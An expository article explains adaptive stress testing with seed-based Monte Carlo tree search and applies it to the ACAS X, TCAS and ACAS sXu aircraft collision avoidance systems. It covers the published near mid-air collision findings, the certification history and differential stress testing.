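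Replay fails if any randomness comes from a source other than the seeds, such as the computer's clock or parallel processes that finish in varying order. The same list of seeds then leads to different situations in different runs, and the search wrongly averages their results together. The code in AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.mcts*, part of a Python package for adaptive stress testing, checks for this problem. After a search, it replays each of the best paths and stops with an error if the total reward has changed.

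### One run of the search

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that MCTS evaluates situations by sampling and averaging the results. MCTS-SA, the version for seed-action simulators, does this on a tree whose nodes are lists of seeds.

For each node s, the program stores N(s), the number of visits. For each seed a tried there, it stores N(s,a), the number of times it was tried, and Q(s,a), the average total reward from that step to the end of the run. The tree starts empty. Each iteration simulates one complete run from the starting state and has four stages.

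In the *search* stage, the program follows the tree from its root. At each node it either draws a new seed or picks one it has tried there before, then steps the simulator with it. In the *expansion* stage, it reaches a list of seeds that isn't in the tree yet and adds that list as a new node. From there it performs a *rollout*, drawing a random seed at every step until the run ends. In the *update* stage, it goes back along the part of the path that lies in the tree and updates the averages there with the result.

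If the program picks an existing seed, it takes the one with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c·√(log N(s) / N(s,a)).

The first term is higher for seeds that have done well, and the second is a bonus for seeds with few visits. The constant c sets the size of the bonus, and Lee and colleagues use c = 100. Suppose a node has had 100 visits, seed A has an average of −300 after 40 visits, and seed B has an average of −350 after five. The bonuses are 34 and 96, so A scores −266 and B scores −254, and the program picks B even though A has the higher average.

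A second rule determines when the program draws a new seed. A typical seed is a 32-bit integer with about 4.3 billion possible values. Without a limit, the program would draw a new seed on nearly every visit, and the search would amount to direct Monte Carlo. *Progressive widening* allows a new seed only while the number of seeds at the node is below k·N(s)^α. With the published settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node receives new seeds on its 1st, 3rd, 6th and 9th visits, and less often after that.

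The program also records the best path so far separately. The best path usually comes from a rollout, and the tree doesn't store individual rollouts, so without this record the program could find a failure and then lose it. At the end it returns the recorded list of seeds, which a tester can replay to watch the failure.

### How much of a run the tree controls

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues set a maximum of 50 steps and 2,000 iterations. The widening rule then gives the root about 0.5 × 2,000^0.85 ≈ 320 seeds. If the program spread its visits evenly, each seed would get about six visits. A node with six visits would get two seeds of its own, and the tree would end about four steps from the start. The other 46 steps of every run would be random draws from the disturbance model, as in direct Monte Carlo.

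Selection makes the visits uneven, and how uneven depends on how large the differences in average reward are relative to c. The selection formula approximates the outcome when one of the 320 seeds is better than all the others, assuming for simplicity that all the seeds are available from the start and their averages stay fixed.

| Advantage of the best seed in average reward | Visits to the best seed | Visits to each other seed |
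|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 50 | 21 | 6 |
| 100 | 245 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 1,435 | 1.8 |

An advantage of 10 has almost no effect on the search, while a seed with an advantage of 200 receives most of it. If a seed with an advantage of 100 turned up at every level, the tree would follow the favoured line for roughly ten steps, and about forty steps would still be left to chance.

The rewards in the aircraft tests are large compared with c. In Lee and colleagues' 2015 performance comparison, the best paths have average rewards between about −2,200 and −1,400, so two runs from the same start can probably differ by several hundred. The search is therefore likely to concentrate strongly, and their picture of a tree after 1,000 iterations does show a few deep branches among many shallow ones.

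But the search may concentrate on the wrong seeds. After its first visit, a seed's average comes from a single run in which nearly all the later steps were random. Late in the search, a seed with one visit has a bonus of about 276, compared with 112 for a seed with six, so the program won't retry a one-visit seed if its run scored more than about 165 below the average of the others. It may therefore drop many seeds because of an unlucky rollout rather than anything that happened in their own step. A larger c would protect these seeds but make the tree shallower.

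A smaller α makes the tree narrower and deeper. With α = 0.5, the root would get only about 22 seeds, each with around 90 visits, but the best of 22 random disturbances is usually worse than the best of 320.

### Averages, commitments and cost

Averaging makes sense in a game, where the opponent's replies are uncertain. In AST, a list of seeds always produces the same run, and the tester wants the single best path. Suppose nine of ten runs through seed A end with a total reward of −500 and one ends with −40, while all ten runs through seed B end with −400. A has the better path, but its average is −454, so the search favours B unless A's bonus makes up the difference.

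With enough runs this corrects itself, because visits to A shift toward its good continuation and raise A's average. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that tree search with progressive widening converges to the optimum as the number of iterations grows, but that gives little assurance at 2,000 iterations. Their 2015 paper lists the distribution of rollout rewards among the information that the search could use but didn't. One way to use it would be to consider the best rollout through each seed as well as the average.

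The 2015 algorithm depends on averages even more. At each step of the run, it completes all its iterations, commits to the seed with the highest average, and starts a new search from the next step. The later algorithm, published in a journal in 2020, runs a single search from the starting state without committing to any seed, and returns the best path it has found.

Committing gives each later step a full search of its own and lets the tree guide the whole run. However, the program can't undo an early mistake, and it chooses the first seed when nearly everything that follows is still random.

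Committing also requires far more simulation if the number of iterations per search stays the same. The single search simulates 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps, or up to 100,000 steps in total. Running 2,000 iterations for each of 50 decisions takes 100,000 runs and up to five million steps. This matches the formula AST Toolbox gives for the number of simulator calls, which is iterations times the square of the path length. AST Toolbox offers both modes and uses multiple trees by default.

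This makes the published settings ambiguous. Both papers give 2,000 iterations for two-aircraft encounters and report the same find rate and the same densities for individual near mid-air collisions (NMACs). The results probably come from the same experiments, although the algorithms in the two papers would need very different numbers of runs. Anyone who compares another method with these results at "2,000 iterations" could misjudge the computing effort by a factor of 50.

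The 2015 pseudocode also contains an error. When the search revisits a seed, the program looks up the stored reward and next state without advancing the simulator. A literal implementation would therefore start the next rollout from the wrong simulator state. The later pseudocode steps the simulator every time, so it is safer to copy.

Lytskjold and Mengshoel (2023), in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, compared the two approaches in a simple simulation of two vessels, making 200 searches of 9,000 runs with each. Their committing version fixes the most visited seed after every 500 runs and keeps the part of the tree below it. The single-search method found a collision in 71 of its 200 searches and the committing version in 59. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but the result gives no reason to prefer committing when runs take little computation.

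Replay adds to the computation that committing requires. In the single search, every run also starts from the beginning, but only its first few steps repeat earlier ones. With commitments, the fixed part of the path grows until almost the whole run is repetition. Over a 50-step path, about half of the five million steps would be replay.

A simulator that can save and restore its state avoids this. In a detailed simulation of an autonomous ferry, with 25 steps per run, Lytskjold and Mengshoel's program saved the state at each new commitment and started later runs from there. The average run took 0.517 seconds, compared with 0.938 seconds for the single search with complete runs. This is about the expected reduction, since the simulated part of the run shrinks from 25 steps to 3 as the search advances. The ACAS X binary's state, however, couldn't be saved.

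### What seeds cannot do

Numerically close seeds produce unrelated disturbances. If seed 41 makes a pilot turn at nearly the right moment, seed 42 may produce a steep climb or nothing unusual. The search can therefore only keep a disturbance or draw another at random, whereas an optimiser that controlled the turn rate directly could make a promising disturbance slightly stronger.

A seed also sets all the disturbances of a step together. Suppose an NMAC requires a particular kind of command from each of two pilots in the same second, and each command has a one in twenty chance of being drawn. A search that controlled the pilots separately would need about twenty draws for each. With a shared seed, both commands appear together only about once in 400 draws, and the search can't keep one pilot's command while it looks for a better one from the other. Separate generators for each aircraft would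 remove this limit, but the simulator's developers would have to provide them.

Uniformly random seeds also restrict the search, because they produce disturbances with the frequencies of the disturbance model. Likelihood therefore affects both the reward and which disturbances the search tries. A disturbance with a probability of one in a thousand has only a 27% chance of appearing among 320 seeds at the root, and deeper nodes have far fewer seeds. If a failure depends on several such disturbances in succession, this search will almost certainly miss it, however high its reward.

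That can be an advantage for a tester who wants likely failures. A normally distributed disturbance is five or more standard deviations from its mean only about once in 1.7 million draws, so the search will hardly ever try the absurdly violent swerves that some reward functions penalize too lightly. But if the search finds no failures, the tester can conclude less from that result, because the search tried very few unusual disturbances.

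A list of seeds is also a poor permanent record of a failure. If a new version of the simulator draws its random numbers in a different order, the old seeds produce a different run. Testers who want to repeat a failure after changing the software should save the disturbances as well.

### Software and recent variants

Lee and colleagues released their program as the open-source Julia package AdaptiveStressTesting.jl. *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021) describes a successor at Stanford that adds deep reinforcement learning, the cross-entropy method (a stochastic optimiser), and random search as a baseline. Moss recommends using seeds when the user has no direct access to the probability distributions or the environment is complex, and sampling directly when the user wants finer control. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last code change as February 2024.

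*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), an early application of that package, tested software that predicts an aircraft's path and required a change to the tree search. The reward depends on the whole predicted trajectory, so it comes at the end of the run instead of at each step.

The Python package AST Toolbox connects a user's simulator to Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. According to AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.mcts.AdaptiveStressTestingRandomSeed*, if the simulator uses a standard Gym action space, the toolbox uses the seed to sample from that space, not from the disturbance model as in MCTS-SA. Gym samples uniformly from a bounded range, so extreme disturbances come up as often as ordinary ones from an equally wide interval, and only the reward discourages them. If the action space isn't a standard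 one, the toolbox passes the seed to the simulator unchanged.

NASA's *AdaStress*, also in Julia, offers two interfaces. With a "blackbox" simulation, the package only sets a seed. With a "graybox" simulation, it can sample the random variables itself or choose their values. Moss uses the words differently, calling the system under test a blackbox and the simulator around it a graybox. NASA warns that code written for one package won't work with the other without changes.

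By default, the tree search in AdaStress runs 1,000 iterations with k = 1, α = 0.7 and c = 1, and keeps the ten best paths. This gives about 126 seeds at the root. With c = 1, the bonus for a seed with one visit is only 2.6. NASA suggests a reward of around 375 for reaching a failure in a 30-step run with normally distributed disturbances. The bonus has almost no effect next to rewards of that size, so a user should probably raise c.

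In 2025 and 2026, the ideas behind these packages have spread more than the packages have changed. The JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) presented new teaching notebooks for the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, with aircraft collision avoidance as the case study.

*Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov, 2026) uses MCTS-SA to plan wear tests for computer chips. Its aim is nearly the reverse of AST's, because the planner has to wear a simulated chip down enough to measure one kind of ageing without destroying it through two others. Each seed selects a voltage, a current, a temperature and a duration. Over 5,000 iterations, the share of successful tests rose from 20% in the first 500 to over 54% in the last 500, so the search learned to return to good choices.

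This problem may not need seeds. The four settings have only 4 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 288 combinations, which a planner could list and choose from directly. With 32-bit seeds, each combination corresponds to about 15 million seeds. Unless the program merges them, two seeds that select the same settings become separate branches, and the search has to evaluate the same settings twice.

Lytskjold and Mengshoel used neural networks to make the random part of each run less random. Their design borrows from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. One network chooses the disturbances during rollouts, and another estimates the value of each choice in the tree. With both networks, their committing version found collisions in 78 of 200 searches, compared with 59 without networks and 71 for MCTS-SA. The lead over MCTS-SA is too small to rule out chance. With only the value network, it found collisions in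 41 searches, clearly fewer than MCTS-SA. Both networks also need the vessels' positions and headings as input, and the seed method was designed to work without that information.

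## Aircraft collision avoidance: the tests of ACAS X

TCAS and its designated successor, ACAS X, are the last protection against a mid-air collision when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Up to once a second, the system calculates the distance, direction and altitude of nearby aircraft, mainly from the replies of their transponders (radios that respond to an interrogation signal). If another aircraft comes close, the system announces "traffic, traffic" in the cockpit and the pilots look for the other aircraft. If a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away, the system issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep the current vertical speed.

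A normal climb advisory is an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the system can later strengthen it to 2,500 or reverse it. If both aircraft carry such equipment, the units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS but uses a different method to choose.

### A set of rules and a table of costs

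*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS as a collection of rules. TCAS projects the current courses of both aircraft in straight lines. If the projected paths come too close too soon, it calculates how much vertical separation a standard climb and a standard descent would each give, allowing the pilot five seconds to react. It selects the direction that gives more separation, then the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough. Many further rules cover exceptions, which makes TCAS hard to change. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS advisory to climb. The programmers' fix was fairly small, but according to Aerospace America it took them nearly 15 years to prove it safe and win approval.

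ACAS X looks up its advisories in a table that its developers compute in advance. They describe an encounter as a Markov decision process whose state consists of the relative altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. In this model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot takes a random time to respond. A collision carries a very large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one. A program works backward from the moment of closest approach and calculates the expected penalty for each advisory in each state. In flight, the sensors don't give the exact state, so the software averages the expected penalties over the plausible states and picks the advisory with the lowest average. A desktop computer can produce a new table in 10 to 15 minutes.

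The ACAS X table minimizes the average cost against an aircraft whose random accelerations average out to zero. In AST, a search agent chooses those accelerations and can keep pushing in the same harmful direction for several seconds. The table may do badly against such a sequence, because rare sequences hardly affect the average.

### Why some near mid-air collisions remain

Suppose a pilot in level flight receives an advisory to climb. The pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates upward at a quarter of g until the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. It takes about 10.5 seconds from the advisory to gain the 100 feet of vertical separation needed to avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC). If the other aircraft turns or dives into the way less than 10.5 seconds before the closest approach, even a perfect advisory comes too late to gain that separation.

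Earlier advisories would cause more false alarms, and the values in the ACAS X table fix this trade-off in advance. In a simplified example plotted by Katz and colleagues, when two aircraft approach in level flight at nearly the same altitude, the table gives no advisory until it is clearer which will end up higher. It also gives none in the last moments before a collision that neither climbing nor descending could prevent. Sensor errors add to the remaining risk.

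Lee and colleagues reproduce evaluations of this risk from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In nearly six million simulated encounters from a model of US airspace, an NMAC occurred in about 0.017% of encounters with ACAS Xa and 0.022% with TCAS. In a different set of 100,000 encounters, the rates were 1.9% and 4.1%. The ACAS Xa rate was about a hundred times higher in the second set, so an NMAC probability means little without knowing which encounters it covers. These rates are per close encounter, not per flight, and Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is an actual collision.

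### The simulated encounters

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues took the starting situations from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model (LLCEM), a statistical model fitted to radar recordings of US air traffic. One part of LLCEM describes how two aircraft are placed at their closest approach, and the other describes how their pilots' commands change from second to second. The model is called "correlated" because air traffic control often makes the movements of two aircraft depend on each other. Lee and colleagues used it to get realistic starting situations that were likely to lead to an NMAC, so each search begins after the earlier layers of protection have failed.

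Both aircraft carry the same ACAS Xa prototype, and their sensors have no noise. The pilots' commands are the only disturbance. While no advisory is active, LLCEM supplies random values for the acceleration along the flight path, the vertical speed and the turn rate. When the first advisory arrives, the pilot continues as intended for five seconds, then complies perfectly. If ACAS X strengthens or reverses an advisory, the pilot follows the old one for another three seconds. An advisory fixes only the vertical speed, so the turns remain random even while the pilot complies.

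The Air Current reports an FAA statement that only 65% of real pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend. In this simulator, no pilot ignores an advisory throughout an encounter, so the search can't find an NMAC caused by a pilot doing so, however likely that is in practice.

The miss distance, a straight line between the aircraft at their closest point, does not always reflect how close a run came to an NMAC. Lee and colleagues call it a good measure because it shrinks as the aircraft approach and reaches its minimum at an NMAC. But two aircraft that pass 450 feet apart at the same altitude have an NMAC, while two that pass with one directly 110 feet above the other do not, even though their miss distance is smaller. The reward still ranks the run with the NMAC higher, since an NMAC brings no distance penalty. Until the search has found an NMAC, however, it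 may concentrate on runs where one aircraft passes just over 100 feet above the other. Dividing the horizontal distance by 500 feet and the vertical distance by 100 feet, and using the larger result, would match the definition of an NMAC exactly.

### What the find rates mean

In the two-aircraft study, Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starts, with 2,000 iterations per search and at most 50 one-second steps per run, and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of them. In the three-aircraft study, they used 1,000 iterations per search and found NMACs from 25 of 100 starts.

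The 18% is a *find rate*, the share of starts from which the search found a failure, and almost nothing can be inferred from it about how often ACAS X fails. Suppose that an NMAC is possible from only those 18 starts, and has a chance of one in a thousand from each. If starts were picked at random from the 100 and the pilots flew according to LLCEM, an NMAC would then occur about once in 5,600 runs. If the chance were one in a million instead, it would occur about once in 5.6 million runs. The find rate would be 18% in both cases if the search succeeded from all 18 starts. In the Lincoln Laboratory evaluation, which used a later version of ACAS Xa, the share of sampled LLCEM encounters that ended in an NMAC was about a thousand times lower than 18%.

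The other 82 starts are not evidence of safety. A search returns the run with the highest reward, whether or not that run contains an NMAC. Lee and colleagues write that if it doesn't, either no NMAC is reachable from that start or the search failed to find one. The search certainly missed NMACs from some starts, because in a separate test it kept finding more as they gave it more computing time.

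The 25% for three aircraft isn't directly comparable with the 18%. The three-aircraft searches ran for half as many iterations and took their starting positions from an artificial arrangement called the Star model. This model places the aircraft at equal angles on a circle and sends them toward the centre, which they would reach after about 40 seconds. Even under identical conditions, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

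### A climb that starts from below

One NMAC from the two-aircraft study, described most fully by Lee and colleagues in 2015, shows how an advisory that is right when ACAS X issues it can become wrong before the pilot acts on it. Two aircraft turn toward each other while flying between about 2,000 and 2,800 feet, which shortens the time available. Aircraft 1, the higher aircraft, also changes its vertical speed twice before any advisory. ACAS X then advises its pilot to climb, and advises the other pilot to level off and later to descend.

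The aircraft cross in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot reacts. Aircraft 1 is now below aircraft 2, so when its pilot begins to climb as instructed, it climbs toward aircraft 2. ACAS X then reverses both advisories, instructing aircraft 1 to descend and aircraft 2 to climb. It later strengthens these advisories, but the NMAC still occurs 36 seconds after the start.

A rough calculation shows why the reversal comes too late. If each aircraft is moving toward the other's altitude at 1,500 feet per minute, the vertical gap closes by 50 feet per second. Both pilots follow the old advisories for another three seconds, which closes the gap by 150 feet. Stopping the vertical movement at a quarter of g then takes about three more seconds, during which the gap closes by nearly 80 feet. If the aircraft are less than about 230 feet apart in altitude when ACAS X issues the reversal,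 they will still reach the same altitude, unless they pass each other horizontally first.

Both pilots comply with every advisory in this encounter and the sensors make no errors, but one pilot's own manoeuvre comes at the wrong moment. Lee and colleagues treat the crossing as one cause among several, because the turns and the earlier vertical manoeuvres also contributed. Nearly all the NMACs they found had more than one cause.

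### Fast turns, contrary manoeuvres and sudden climbs

Lee and colleagues sorted the NMACs by hand into types but didn't report how many belonged to each. In one of several that involve fast turns, one aircraft turns at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descends steeply. ACAS X infers the other aircraft's course from distance, angle and altitude, and a fast turn makes the time to closest approach much shorter than it had seemed. The aircraft meet almost head-on after 48 seconds, and ACAS X never issues a reversal. Lee and colleagues consider this combination very unlikely in real operations.

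In other cases the pilot first moves against the advisory. This can happen even when the pilot obeys, because of the five-second delay: a pilot who was about to descend when told to climb will descend for five seconds before responding. ACAS X resolved most of these cases, and usually only a very aggressive contrary manoeuvre led to an NMAC.

The most abrupt failures begin with two aircraft in level flight at different altitudes. Just as they are about to pass, one suddenly accelerates vertically toward the other, too late for any advisory to help. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots would have heard the "traffic, traffic" warning, which has no effect on the simulated pilots. The designers could make ACAS X intervene before every such pass, but this would add alerts to the vast majority of passes, in which nothing happens.

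### A deadlock among three aircraft

The three-aircraft study found a different kind of failure, in which coordination between the ACAS X units breaks down. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages to agree which will go up and which will go down. Three aircraft form three pairs, each with two possible agreements, so there are eight combinations. In six of them, one aircraft climbs, one descends, and the third receives conflicting messages and stays level while the others go around it. In the other two, the agreements are circular and can't all be followed, because aircraft 1 should pass above aircraft 2, aircraft 2 above aircraft 3, and aircraft 3 above aircraft 1.

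In the encounter that Lee and colleagues plot, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. ACAS X gave each of them a special multi-threat advisory with the same vertical speed, so as they complied, they kept closing in horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurred after 38 seconds.

When Lee and colleagues reported this, the ACAS X developers already knew that coordination in pairs could produce such a deadlock, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The result is still good evidence that the method works, because the search had no information about the coordination rules and found a weakness that experts considered real and important.

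In another three-aircraft NMAC, an aircraft has one neighbour below it and another coming down from above. ACAS X directs the middle aircraft's pilot to cross the other aircraft's altitude rather than stay between the two, and the NMAC follows after 39 seconds. Lee and colleagues call the test somewhat unfair and doubt that a satisfactory solution exists. The Star model's starting conditions don't come from recorded traffic, so the study can't show how often real aircraft get into such a position.

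### Direct sampling from the same starts

Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with direct Monte Carlo. Both methods used the same 100 two-aircraft starts, the same reward and the same computing time on a laptop, and each returned the best run it had found. Comparing by time is fairer than comparing by number of runs, because the tree search also spends time maintaining its tree. The tree search found more NMACs as it was given more time, while direct Monte Carlo found none at any time limit, up to about 2,500 seconds.

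The tree search clearly outperformed direct sampling, but direct sampling is a weak baseline because it learns nothing from earlier runs. A much simpler search could have used the same seeds and miss distance. It would keep the best run so far, replace one seed at random, and keep the change if the reward improved. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the success is due to the tree and how much to the miss distance. Lee and colleagues also did not test importance sampling or the cross-entropy method, two stronger methods that Katz and colleagues list for aircraft encounters. The cross-entropy method adjusts the sampling distribution over several rounds until failures become common.

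The fixed starts also put direct sampling at a disadvantage, because analysts who use it normally draw a new starting situation for every run. Two thousand runs from each of 100 starts make 200,000 runs. At the rate in the Lincoln Laboratory evaluation, that many newly drawn LLCEM encounters would contain about 35 NMACs. This estimate is rough, because the evaluation used a later prototype and safety evaluations of ACAS X normally include sensor errors. But it suggests that direct sampling is better at collecting examples than the comparison makes it look.

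The difference probably comes from a few dangerous starts. If one start in 5,000 almost always leads to an NMAC, an analyst who draws a new start for every run will soon find some of them, but a set of 100 fixed starts has only a 2% chance of including any.

If every encounter in the Lincoln Laboratory set counts equally, about a thousand of the six million led to an NMAC with ACAS Xa. These show what a typical NMAC looks like better than 18 search results do, because they are more numerous and more representative. AST is more useful for studying a particular starting situation, such as one from an incident report, or when millions of runs are impractical.

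### The part AST played in certification

Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers while the system was still changing. On 20 September 2018 RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the next standard for airborne collision avoidance. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case that led to this decision. Those results included a comparison of ACAS X with TCAS, which searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems would fail.

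It is hard to judge how much AST contributed. The developers also had the results of more than 75 million simulated encounters from a single data set. They flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of flight tests, which exposed several performance problems, and then tried ACAS Xa for nine months in flights across the United States. Katz and colleagues, who include several of the system's developers, devote a few sentences to AST in their account of how ACAS X was validated. Neither of the two main AST papers reports a change to ACAS X that came from a failure AST had found first. The evidence best supports the view that AST gave the developers a set of difficult cases to examine, and that none of these cases persuaded them or RTCA to stop work on ACAS X.

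The 18% and 25% find rates also come from tests of an early prototype, version 0.8.5. The Lincoln Laboratory figures are for version 0.10.3, and the published studies don't repeat the plain AST searches on that version.

### ACAS X in 2026

In their 2020 journal article, Lee and colleagues expected airlines to adopt ACAS X widely "in the near future". The International Civil Aviation Organization's provisions for ACAS Xa, set out in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, became applicable in November 2022. Since March 2025, according to FlightGlobal, a European Union rule has let larger passenger aircraft carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS.

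Airlines have not adopted ACAS X. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) states that nobody had deployed ACAS Xa in Europe by June 2026. A product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment and is developing ACAS X, told AIN that the system wouldn't enter service until sometime in the 2030s. Current US rules would require it only on entirely new aircraft types. The International Federation of Airworthiness writes that ACAS X is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft, but AIN's account is more specific and cites a company that would sell the equipment.

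The adoption of ACAS X may speed up after a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board afterwards recommended ACAS X for new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS, and in June 2026 the House and Senate were still negotiating over two bills that deal with collision avoidance equipment. However, the current ACAS Xa would not have told the jet's pilots to climb, because both it and TCAS withhold resolution advisories at low altitude. An FAA manager quoted in FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* said that either system would have issued only a traffic alert. The safety board therefore also wants the FAA to study whether it can safely lower those altitude limits.

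### Searches on the version for small drones

AST has been used for longer in the development of ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft systems (UASs) that fly beyond their operator's sight. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues describe this work in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, a paper for a January 2022 conference. They count a failure only if two of these aircraft come within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. They replaced the tree search with proximal policy optimization, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a neural network in small, limited steps, and found that it performed significantly better.

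Lipkis and colleagues favor AST not only for its speed but also because it needs much less guidance from testers about which encounters are likely to be dangerous. Testers can make direct sampling find failures sooner by choosing encounters they expect to be dangerous. But independent testers are supposed to discover problems nobody expected, and choosing encounters by hand steers them back to the problems experts already have in mind. With AST, the tester still has to choose the starts, the disturbances and the miss distance.

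*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) gives some details of a test of ACAS sXu at NASA. The disturbances were again the pilots' commands for turning, climbing and accelerating, but the pilots complied after one second instead of five. The trained network produced a failure in 97% of cases.

This doesn't mean ACAS sXu is worse than the ACAS Xa prototype, which had a find rate of 18%. The network had learned from many earlier runs, whereas the tree search started from scratch in each encounter. The simulated drones are also more agile than airliners. They can accelerate at up to half of g but follow vertical advisories at only a quarter to a third of g, so a hostile manoeuvre can be stronger than the one meant to escape it. A network that nearly always causes a failure may also do so with very unlikely commands,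 because the find rate doesn't measure how likely the failures are.

Lipkis and Agogino plot only one encounter, a "freeze failure", and it is also hard to interpret. Its caption gives a closest approach of 183 feet, in the last of the 18 seconds shown. That is well outside their 50-foot limit, so the plot either stops just before the failure or shows a near miss.

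## Finding failures that one system has and another does not

The developers of ACAS X needed to know whether it would allow near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that TCAS would have prevented. They couldn't learn this from plain AST, because it searches for failures of one system, and many of those failures would also occur with the other. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) extended AST to *differential adaptive stress testing* (DAST), which searches for the most likely path on which the system under test fails and a second system, the *baseline*, does not.

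DAST runs two copies of the simulator side by side, identical except that one contains the system under test and the other contains the baseline. At each time step the search agent picks one seed, and both copies use it to draw their disturbances. Together the two copies behave like one larger simulator that takes seeds, so the tree search needs no changes.

### A reward with five terms

Let d₁ and d₂ be the miss distances in the test run and the baseline run, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities (or densities) of the disturbances in each. The reward is the sum of five terms.

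| Term | When it applies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| +R_E | the test run ends in failure | rewards a failure of the system under test |
| −d₁ | the test run ends without failure | leads the search toward such a failure |
| −R_E | the baseline run ends in failure | cancels the reward for encounters that defeat both systems |
| +d₂ | the baseline run ends without failure | keeps the baseline away from failure |
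| log p₁ + log p₂ | at each step until both runs have ended | favours likely disturbances in both runs |

The first four terms add up to R_E + d₂ if only the system under test fails, and to zero if both fail. If neither fails, they add up to d₂ − d₁, which has no upper limit. Suppose the aircraft pass 2,000 feet apart in the test run and 10,000 feet apart in the baseline run. This harmless pair scores 8,000, while an NMAC in the test run with a baseline miss distance of 1,000 feet scores R_E + 1,000. Leaving likelihood aside, the search ranks the NMAC first only if R_E is above 7,000. A much smaller R_E would be enough if d₂ were capped. Neither of the two papers on DAST lists R_E among its settings.

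The fifth term counts some events twice. If a turn with a 1% chance occurs while the two runs are still identical, it occurs in both copies, and the penalty is 2 × 4.6 = 9.2. After the runs diverge, a 1% event in just one copy brings a penalty of 4.6. The reward therefore penalizes rare disturbances less once the systems have begun to behave differently, although the disturbances are no more likely then. In the 2018 version, the fifth term also stops as soon as either run fails, so whatever the baseline's pilots do after that carries no penalty. In the later journal article by Lee and colleagues, the term continues until both runs have ended.

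### Why replaying failures is not enough

A tester could use plain AST to find failures of the new system and then replay them on the old one. Lee and colleagues consider this better than replaying random encounters, but point out that the search ignores how the old system behaves. Suppose that from one starting situation both systems fail on a path with a likelihood of one in a million, and only the new system fails on another path with a likelihood of one in a hundred million. AST returns the first path because it has the higher reward. The tester replays it, sees that the old system fails too, and discards it. AST never returns the second path, which is the one the tester wanted. Keeping the ten best paths may not help, since they can all be variants of the first.

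This problem gets worse the more alike the two systems are, because they share more of their failures. DAST avoids it by including the baseline's outcome in the reward from the beginning. This requires a second simulation for every run. Each search took Lee and colleagues three hours on one processor, about twice as long as plain AST, so 2,700 searches took about 8,100 processor-hours. The argument for DAST over replay is convincing, but neither paper tests it experimentally.

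### When the same seed stops meaning the same event

As long as both systems give the same advice, the aircraft in the two runs are in the same state, and the same seed gives them the same disturbances. Once a pilot in one run starts to follow an advisory that the other system hasn't issued, the states differ, and the disturbances may differ too. Lee and colleagues say the seed "automatically allows" this. The disturbances should be able to differ because the disturbance model depends on the state, so a command that is normal in one run may be very unlikely in the other.

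But the two systems then no longer face the same events. If a pilot turns toward the other aircraft in the ACAS X run but flies straight on in the TCAS run, TCAS may do better by luck. The term +d₂ steers the search toward such cases, because it rewards any seed that moves the baseline's aircraft apart, whatever the cause.

One published ACAS X failure is open to this doubt. Two aircraft, one climbing and one descending, each approach the other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advises both pilots to level off, but the aircraft cross in altitude before they can do so. ACAS X then strengthens its advisories in the original directions, which now bring the aircraft back together. In the TCAS run there is no advisory and no NMAC, so the safe outcome depends entirely on what the simulated pilots happened to do.

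Epidemic modellers have the same difficulty when they simulate an outbreak with and without a vaccine. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) distinguish two reasons why runs with the same seed differ. The vaccine lowers a person's risk, so a random number that would have meant infection may no longer do so. This is the effect the modellers want to measure. But if the program draws an extra number for each vaccinated person, each extra draw shifts all later ones by one place and changes unrelated events, so even a placebo changes who falls ill.

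This shift affects DAST less because DAST resets the random number generator with a new seed at every step, but it can still happen within a step. If the program skips the draw for a pilot's vertical command while that pilot follows an advisory, the number that would have set that command may set a turn instead. This can recur at each step until the advisory ends.

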